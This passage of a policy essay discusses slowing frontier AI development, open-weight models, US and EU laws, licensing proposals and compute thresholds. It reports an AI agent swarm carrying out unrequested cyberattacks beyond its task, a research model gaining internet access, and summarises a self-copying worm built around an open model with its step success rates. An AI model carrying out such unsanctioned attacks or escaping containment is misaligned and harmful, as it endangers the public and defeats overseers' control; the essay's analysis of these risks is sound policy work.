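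In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

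Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. It made no such commitment to limit its pace, which Amodei said would need coordination across the industry and, for some measures, government support.

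Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of powerful ones. Researchers can now learn a great deal by studying how current models go wrong. He argues that if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

By November, Anthropic had slowed its own development somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, but sets out voluntary steps. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work and quotes Amodei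 calling six weeks "very substantial". The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic will now also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build the next ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. These waits would delay research by less than their full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model made them 30% more productive than the last, a 14-day wait would set the lab back by about three days and a 90-day wait by about three weeks.

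A 14-day wait between models does very little to slow today's research. It would matter much more if AI could design its own successors in days, a feedback loop that hasn't fully formed. A lab could then produce at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

### How much time a pause buys

OpenAI has shown that a lab can pause on its own. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The pause made sense whatever other developers were doing, because the danger came from OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI could fix it alone. In those eleven days, OpenAI also lost little of its lead over open models, which trail by about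 three months on average.

A lab that pauses can delay a dangerous capability everywhere only until another developer reaches it. A single American lab's closest rival is usually another American lab, so pausing alone might delay the frontier by only a few weeks. Open models become the main limit on the length of the delay only if the frontier labs pause together.

Suppose the leading labs pause for *P* months, and open developers, who trail them by *g* months, keep their pace. After *g* months, the open developers reach the level at which the leaders stopped, so the pause holds the frontier still for *P* or *g* months, whichever is shorter. With a three-month gap, a six-month pause holds the frontier still for three months, and the open developers are three months ahead when the leaders start again. With a nine-month gap, the same pause holds it still for the full six months, and the leaders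 still have a three-month lead at the end.

The table varies the followers' pace. It measures the distances in months of progress at the normal pace.

| Gap when leaders stop | Followers' pace | Followers catch up after | Position after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Normal | 3 months | Followers 3 months ahead |
| 3 months | Normal until they catch up, then half | 3 months | Followers 1.5 months ahead |
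| 3 months | Half throughout | 6 months | Level |
| 9 months | 1.5 times normal | 6 months | Level |
| 9 months | Normal | 9 months | Followers 3 months behind |
| 9 months | Half throughout | 18 months | Followers 6 months behind |

If leading labs paused training, followers might also slow down, because some of their progress comes from distilling the leaders' models and learning from their successes what is worth trying. But followers could keep copying the models already released until they caught up, and would slow down only then, as in the second row. To slow them from the first day, the leaders would also have to withdraw their best models from customers or get much better at blocking distillation.

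Half the normal pace is only an illustration. If Lambert is right that distillation did little for Kimi K3, followers might slow down only a little, even at the frontier. But they would also have to do their own exploring with far fewer chips than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Followers could also speed up by using open models for more of their own research engineering. But the public gap probably understates the leaders' lead, because labs have unreleased models, which followers can't distil. And if leaders have recently been moving twice as fast as followers, as they might if automation has helped them more, three months of the leaders' progress would take followers six months to match. That has the same effect as the third row of the table.

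None of the plausible gaps is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. If followers are six months behind, a two-year pause by the leaders holds the frontier still for only six months unless something also slows the followers. Amodei's answer, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), is to combine domestic rules with strong controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He would also block Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, keep weights and algorithmic secrets under strong security, and crack down on distillation.

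The controls on chips and data centres would limit how many experiments followers could run, and the action on distillation would make them explore more on their own. Better security would prevent a rival from catching up immediately by stealing a frontier model. Together these measures might lengthen a gap of months. They wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded, and they are aimed at China, although an American or European developer could also publish a strong model.

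### Are open models the immediate problem?

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who discloses working for a company that serves open models, argues that worrying about followers distracts from the labs. In danielms's view, the greatest danger is that AI will keep improving itself until nobody can contain it. Current open models aren't intelligent enough to do that and can't work for long enough, and companies outside the frontier lack the compute for the necessary research and training. The labs' internal models are far ahead and probably pulling further away. danielms concludes that governments should force the labs to stop frontier development, and that this doesn't require a ban on open models.

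The point about compute is the best supported, since even Z.ai can run far fewer experiments than OpenAI. The claim that open models can't work for long enough is weaker, since Kimi K3 kept improving its speedrun recipe for three and a half days without help. The evidence that the gap is widening is also weak, because the METR study danielms cites compared Anthropic's progress with its own past, not with open models.

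danielms may be right that open models are not the immediate problem, but the argument also assumes that the leading labs keep advancing. A successful pause could make open models the next problem, because the gap would start to close once the labs stopped, and open developers could reach the frontier within a year. A long pause would have to apply to whoever reached the frontier next, including a Chinese company that planned to publish its weights.

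The opposite complaint is that plans for advanced AI leave out open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises scenarios in which nearly every important event comes from closed models belonging to one or two labs and governments. The outcome in these scenarios depends on power struggles between those few actors, or on whether a leading lab aligns its best model. The essay argues that powerful open models are already widely distributed. Its examples, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, are now well out of date, but much stronger open models have replaced them.

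Clark's newsletter describes a case that no lab's promise would have covered. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere built a prototype computer worm around an open model published in 2025. The worm runs the model on chips in the machines it has broken into and never contacts a company's service, so no company can cut it off. It uses the model to devise a new attack for each target. In tests, it detected a vulnerability about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those it detected, and copied itself after 88% of the successful break-ins, with help from some ready-made tools, so it completed all three steps about 37% of the time.

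A pause at OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop such a worm, which involves no frontier research and needs one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The essay and danielms therefore address mostly different dangers, and both could be right. Runaway self-improvement may be most likely at a lab with vast numbers of chips, and a model far behind the frontier may still be good enough for a criminal.

If danielms is right about the main danger, lab commitments still apply to the systems that matter most, because the labs run those systems on computers they control. Promises about internal use, containment and the security of weights would matter more than promises about what to release. Getting labs to keep those promises would be hard. danielms doesn't expect companies to regulate themselves, and Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution",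 since a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

If the greater danger is misuse of open models, lab commitments mainly affect who gets a capability first and how long everyone else has to prepare. A head start can still be valuable in computer security. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in important software. Patching them is now the slow step. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the British estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking. Defenders therefore have roughly that long before anyone can download a model able to find the same flaws.

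A lab makes good use of that time if it gives defenders early access to the model and keeps attackers out. If it keeps the model to itself, the flaws are still there months later. The same approach would work less well for biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a software patch for a new disease.

### Who measures automation?

A threshold for automated research is useful only if somebody can measure the automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Several track how much of the work AI is doing, using measures such as how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, how the company divides its compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than staff. Others track whether people are still in control. They include how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what it has permission to do,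 and how often it tries to subvert its instructions.

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, since AI leaves detailed logs and frees people to check its work. It could also widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review. No single metric shows which is happening, but a combination of metrics could be alarming. For example, a lab would have good reason to slow down if AI were making more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work.

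The proposal most relevant to pacing is to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. A slowdown helps if safety research catches up during it. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially when an AI system might hide its misbehaviour.

Labs already publish some figures of this kind. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. OpenAI has published a chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which Willison describes as rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August. Spending is a good indicator of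 how much researchers use the agents, but not of how much research they produce with them.

Companies decide which of these figures outsiders see. METR could freely share its main conclusions about Anthropic, but not most of the evidence behind them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, so that a lab could report its compute use without helping its rivals. For companies that report nothing, they suggest that outside researchers estimate headcount and compute from public sources, which is feasible for a well-known developer such as Moonshot.

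Heavy automation would be much harder to detect in a small group working from a downloaded model than in a leading lab. The group's low headcount would make it look unimportant, even though automation is what allows it to need so few people. Its spending would be a better indicator. A group with three employees that spends $576,000 a year running Kimi K3 would be heavily automated by any standard, but probably only the group and the company renting it the chips would know about the bill.

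## Can laws and licences reach people who build on a downloaded model?

A lab's promises bind only that lab, whereas a law can bind people who have promised nothing. But legislators have to define whom the law applies to. Most laws on advanced AI apply to companies that spend heavily on training or earn large revenues, and a group that builds on a downloaded model may do neither.

### Five things a law can regulate

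A law can impose duties on developers based on what kind of company they are, or on anyone who starts a large enough training run. It can also restrict the release of a model's weights, regulate the facilities that house AI chips, or forbid particular uses of AI by anyone.

Suppose a new company has raised $50 million and has twelve employees and no customers. It downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, rents chips and spends $25 million having the model do AI research for six months. If half of that pays for running the AI researchers, the other half buys about 250 experiments the size of OpenRSI's optimiser task. The company then spends its remaining $25 million on one training run, using what it learned to turn the downloaded model into a stronger successor. At October's chip rental price, that run would use somewhat more compute than the EU's threshold and far less than the American ones.

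| What the law regulates | When it could first affect the company | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | When the company meets the legal definition | It has no revenue and few staff |
| Training run | Month seven | The run may be too small, and the 250 experiments certainly are |
| Release of weights | Before the company starts, when Moonshot publishes | Moonshot is in China |
| Facility | The first day | The provider may be abroad or have no duty to check |
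| Use | The first day | The authorities may never find out |

Only a release rule binding Moonshot could have kept the company from getting the model. A release rule could also apply to the successor, but only if the company published it. The company might prefer to keep the successor private and use it to build the next one.

Rules on how models are used apply most widely, at least in principle. Hacking is a crime whatever model the hacker uses and however little it cost to train. But research has no victim to report it, so enforcing a rule against, say, unsupervised automated research would depend on inspections or on employees reporting violations.

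### What developers already owe

California's SB 53 is the model for most American law in this area. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement it, explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check what they claim. The law doesn't require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's public collection of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of compute for it. The twelve-person company's run is too small for the law to cover it. If the company had raised ten times as much and planned a run above the threshold, it would become a frontier developer on the day training began, so the six months of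 research would still come before it had any duties under the law.

Building on an open model makes the definition harder to apply. The law counts the compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning when determining whether a model is a frontier model, so a modest amount of fine-tuning on a very large open model could produce one. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person has used or intends to use. The most natural reading is that Moonshot's compute doesn't count as the company's, so the company could own a frontier model without being a frontier developer. A court or regulator might read the text differently.

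Even the richer version of the company would have few obligations. A frontier developer has to publish a basic report when it deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available for others to use, copy or modify. Publishing weights counts as deployment, but keeping a model for internal research doesn't, so the company could use the successor model to design another without publishing a report. It would still have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger.

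The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This last duty is the most relevant to automated research, but a start-up with investors and no sales is exempt from it however capable its model is. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large frontier developers.

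California's legislators foresaw the problem. In the law's opening findings, they say they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that such companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and new legislation may then be needed. The law also requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, as the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Definitions based on revenue and training compute do fairly well on both counts. A definition based on what a model can do might include the twelve-person company, but the company couldn't be sure until it had tested the finished model.

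New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the Act with California's law and gave rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's financial regulator. The Act has the same compute threshold and, according to Davis Polk, also puts its most significant duties on large developers. It covers models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, so it could apply to a Chinese open model running on a server in Manhattan. But the duties fall on whoever trained the model, and New York would struggle to enforce them against a company in Beijing. Illinois has followed with SB 315, which the Carnegie report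 counts among the frameworks that California inspired. If its definitions resemble California's, the twelve-person company is outside that law too.

The EU's AI Act covers smaller developers and models than the American laws do, because its duties for general-purpose models have no revenue test and its threshold for "systemic risk" is lower. Developers of models above that threshold have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Open models are exempt from some paperwork, but not from the duties on systemic risk.

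Whether the company counts as the provider of its successor model depends on how much compute it added. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used in the original training. A $25 million run would exceed that threshold if Moonshot's training had cost less than about $75 million at the same prices. The Act also applies only when a company puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point, so the company would have no obligations under the Act for a successor it kept in-house.

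### Terms attached to the download

A developer can also attach conditions to the model itself. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade people to use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, which is close to a ban on what the twelve-person company does. Meta relaxed this term with Llama 3.1. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, an earlier open model, was much less restrictive, requiring businesses with very large numbers of users or very high revenue to display the model's name.

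To enforce such a term, the developer has to find out about a breach and decide that a lawsuit is worth the trouble, and it may win only money. A government can't enforce a promise made only to Moonshot. A company that publishes weights to attract users also has little reason to sue them for doing good research. Licences are most useful against established businesses, whose lawyers will insist on following the terms, and would do little to stop a secretive group.

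### Proposals to require approval

In 2023 OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces how American politics then turned against regulation and lawmakers settled on published safety frameworks instead. Licensing is now under discussion again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

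| Proposal | Main control | Earliest effect on the company, if it counts as a developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | When it releases the successor | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal or external deployment | Before it uses the successor itself | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | When it meets the bill's definitions | Introduced in July, since revised |
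| Anthropic's draft | Power to block a model that poses an imminent, very large risk | When an evaluator finds such a risk | Never introduced, under revision |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create full licensing. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would be a strong control on companies that sell access to their models, but it would do less about automated research, because a company can use a model to design its successor without releasing either.

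The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

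The rule on growth would be hard to apply to the twelve-person company. The company's successor model might be only slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro and still be an enormous advance for a company that had no model a year earlier. A regulator would have to measure growth from the downloaded model or from the frontier. A duty on developers to test their own models before internal use also wouldn't obviously cover the six months of research, when the company is using a model that Moonshot developed.

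Delay is another problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the delayed parts would begin in December 2028. If open models lag closed ones by three months, the open models of that December would match closed models that didn't exist when the law passed. The sponsors are still writing the bill. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office published an outline in November and asked for comments (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that the present Congress doesn't pass lapses when the new one meets in early January, and a member has to introduce it again.

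The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. Under its July version, every frontier developer would publish a report when it deployed a model, and the government would license independent verifiers to check the very largest companies. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In a release from his office, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with Trahan, said it focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models". He isn't formally a sponsor of the revised version.

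According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft defined "frontier developer" more narrowly than the state laws do. A company needed more than $50 million in revenue to qualify, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A start-up with no sales could therefore train the most capable model in the world without having any of a frontier developer's obligations.

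Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, sets a higher bar for stopping a model. Under the terms reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that these terms might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its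 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The standard of "imminent" risk fits open models poorly. When a developer publishes weights, there may be no imminent attack. The danger comes from what thousands of people might do with the model over several years, or from what somebody later builds on it. By the time one of those risks is imminent, it is too late for the government to block the release.

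As its title indicates, the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence rather than license it. Officials wouldn't have to approve a system they don't understand, but they would still need a test for whether a project is heading towards superintelligence, and would have to apply it before training finished.

California may move faster than Congress. On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One bill in the new session would require large frontier developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their compute, and would cap the compute they use to build more capable systems. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the state's attorney general among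 the bill's sponsors. These would be the most direct legal limits yet on automated research, but if "large" keeps its present meaning, they would not apply to any company with less than $500 million in revenue.

A broader definition of a developer would close much of this gap. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball counts anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model as its developer. Under this definition, the twelve-person company would become a developer within its first weeks. But so would a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, and thousands of other businesses, unless another part of the law excluded them.

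### Control at the moment of release

Nobody can recall published weights, so the release is the last point when a developer or government can decide who gets a model. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, propose a tiered approach in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. A developer might first offer a model through its own service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. Moonshot did something outwardly similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, releasing the model in October and publishing its weights in November. But a short delay is useful only if somebody tests the model during that time and can stop the next step.

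Some proposals could restrict open models without mentioning them. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. If this duty extended to downloaded copies, no developer of an open model that powerful could comply, so the bill would effectively ban publishing such models. If it covered only the systems a developer runs, it would not restrict publishing open models.

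An American law requiring a licence to release model weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Courts are very suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they publish. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, won rulings that the source code of his encryption program was protected speech and that the government couldn't require a licence to publish it, though the government changed its rules before the courts finally decided the case. Weights are harder to defend as speech, because nobody learns from reading billions of numbers the way programmers learn from reading source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

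The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and bear the burden of proof. A regulator could probably meet similar conditions for AI if it had good tests ready. The longest of Prime Intellect's research runs took a little over a week, so measuring a model's research ability needn't take months. Proving that this ability makes publication dangerous would be much harder, because the harm depends on what other people do with the model.

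Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, consider what a ban on open models would look like and whether it could be implemented. The easiest version would stop American companies from publishing weights. It would be enforceable because these companies have offices and assets in the United States. But it wouldn't affect the strongest open models, which are Chinese. A broader ban would stop American companies from hosting foreign weights. This could work against the large providers that now sell access to Chinese models, and most ordinary customers would switch to something else.

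The broadest ban would make it illegal to possess the weights. Kimi K3 fits on a cheap hard drive, so the police would have about as little success enforcing this ban as they have had with pirated films. Any of these bans would affect a determined research group the least, and would do the most harm to universities, small companies and countries that want to run AI on their own hardware.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an incentive instead. American labs want an antitrust exemption to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. This would give the government a check before release without forcing anyone to accept a licence, and might also avoid much of the constitutional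 problem.

Such a deal would give users a reason to move away from Chinese models, which developers choose partly because American releases are irregular. It would also give everyone a steady supply of better automated researchers, unless the evaluations covered research ability. Rep. Whitesides's bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would require federal pre-deployment tests to measure directly how well a model does AI research on its own. The two proposals would be compatible, but lawmakers would still have to decide what score makes a model too capable to publish.

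All of this depends on China, which hasn't decided how far to let its companies keep publishing their best models. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are subject to Chinese law, so Beijing could stop them much more easily than Washington could. Beijing has a reason not to, since these releases have made Chinese models the default choice for open AI around the world. But China's rivals and criminals can download the same weights, and a government that worries about losing control of information may come to worry about that too. In the meantime, the one clear effect of an American ban would be to leave the choice to China.

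### Can a developer leave research ability out?

If a developer could remove a dangerous skill from a model before publishing it, nobody would have to choose between a full release and none. Moonshot tried this with hacking by leaving material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, published by The Next Web in October 2026, reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the filtering and 33% for its predecessor. Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the new model's gain over its predecessor, and the remaining gain came from general improvement.

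The filtered model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. A model that understands software well can apparently work out a good deal about how to attack it without having read many descriptions of attacks. Filtering might work better for knowledge that is hard to work out, such as a particular laboratory procedure.

Research skill would probably be harder to remove from a model than hacking skill. Descriptions of cyberattacks are fairly recognisable text, but any good programming or science can teach a model the careful habits that separated strong agents from weak ones in the speedrun. Training those habits away would also make the model worse at coding, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

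A narrower filter might instead remove specialist knowledge, such as papers on optimisers or instructions for training across thousands of chips. Anthropic chose similar subjects when it tried to limit Claude Fable 5's help with frontier research. Such a filter might slow an agent that works offline, since the best speedrun recipes closely resembled published methods. But the twelve-person company could give the model the papers to read, or fine-tune it on them.

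This argument rests on how the agents behaved, because Moonshot's test covered only hacking. Researchers could test it properly by training two versions of a model, one without material on machine learning, and comparing them on both research and ordinary programming. If research ability fell much further than programming ability, and stayed low after a little fine-tuning, selective removal would look more promising than it does now.

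### Is licensing worth its cost?

Supporters of licensing point out that the alternatives, such as incident reports and lawsuits, come only after harm. Jacobs says Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". If a frontier lab needed approval before using a model internally, that requirement would also apply when automated research begins, unlike a transparency report or a release rule.

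The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a check before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. With about five frontier labs, the paper suggests, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That is reasonable for five labs, but government testing would fail if five thousand companies had each fine-tuned an open model. The overworked agency would either approve almost everything or hold up harmless products for months.

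Opponents argue that licences burden the companies that obey them and protect the ones that are already large. Suppose an approval costs $2 million in testing and legal fees. That is 4% of the twelve-person company's money and 0.004% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute this year. The smaller company might respond by moving abroad, staying just below the legal definition, or never releasing its model, which would also prevent outsiders from testing it. A group that intends harm wouldn't apply for a licence.

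This objection is strongest against a law that covers everyone who modifies a model. A licence required only of the biggest developers would add little to their costs and exempt most competitors, but it would also exempt the twelve-person company. Legislators have to choose between a light burden and wide coverage, and that choice will get harder if open models keep improving as research tools.

One way to soften it would be to make the first duty very small. A company about to spend, say, $10 million on training from an open model could have to register, name a responsible person and report serious incidents. Testing would be required only for models that then showed dangerous abilities. The twelve-person company would have to register in month seven, which would take little more than filling in a form. The rule would not cover the six months before that, and it would reach only companies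 willing to register, unless another party, such as the firm renting them the chips, also had to report the job.

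## Do training-compute thresholds still pick out the right models?

A rule that made companies register before spending $10 million on training would be a compute threshold stated in dollars. At October's rental price for H100 chips, $10 million buys about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of the American ones. Lawmakers set the existing thresholds higher to cover only a few frontier developers. This approach works only if the models they worry about take far more compute to train than other models.

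### How regulators count training compute

A language model's ability depends heavily on how many parameters it has and how much data it is trained on. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it captures both in one number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one for now, largely because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

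Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, when nobody can yet test its abilities. A company has to reserve thousands of chips for a big run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take. The Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

The guidelines describe two ways to make the estimate. One starts from the hardware:

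$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Training compute (C) is the number of chips (N) times the seconds they run (L), times each chip's peak speed (H), times the share of that speed the developer achieves (U). In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% use, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other method starts from the model:

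$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the EU's threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The formula assumes the model uses all its parameters on every token, so it would greatly overstate the compute for a model like Kimi K3, which uses only a few of its "experts" at a time.

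The estimate of training compute only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that actually took slightly more than 10²⁵. Operations also count the same whatever their precision. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic can reach a threshold for less money.

### The thresholds in force

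| Law | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²³ FLOP | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose | None |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The model counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The model is a "frontier model" | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties |
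| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The model is a "frontier model" | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties |

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the EU amended its AI Act in 2026, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10²⁵ training-compute threshold as in force in September. Developers whose models cross it now face enforcement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to restrict access to models and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

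The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by changing number formats. New York's current text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same two tests in almost the same words but exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. Illinois's definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

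The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined large developers as those spending at least $100 million on compute, and a distillation clause extended the act to smaller models derived from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The legislature dropped both provisions when it copied California's definitions.

### Modifying somebody else's model

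In the EU, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original compute because the same change requires more compute on a bigger model.

People who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it have to use a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $6.3 million at October's price. The twelve-person company's $25 million run is well above this. But if the company found out that Moonshot had used more than about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its own run would be less than a third of Moonshot's total, and these duties would not apply to the company.

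A bigger problem is that the test measures how much training someone added, which is a poor guide to how much the model's abilities changed. OpenRSI's post-training task takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so a group could repeat it a hundred times and still be below the $6.3 million figure.

Modifications can also accumulate. If five companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the last model would have 3.7 times the compute of the first. None of the five would have met the one-third test, unless the Commission compared each version with the first model. The Commission says few modifications may meet the test today and that it may change its approach.

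### What a threshold-sized run costs

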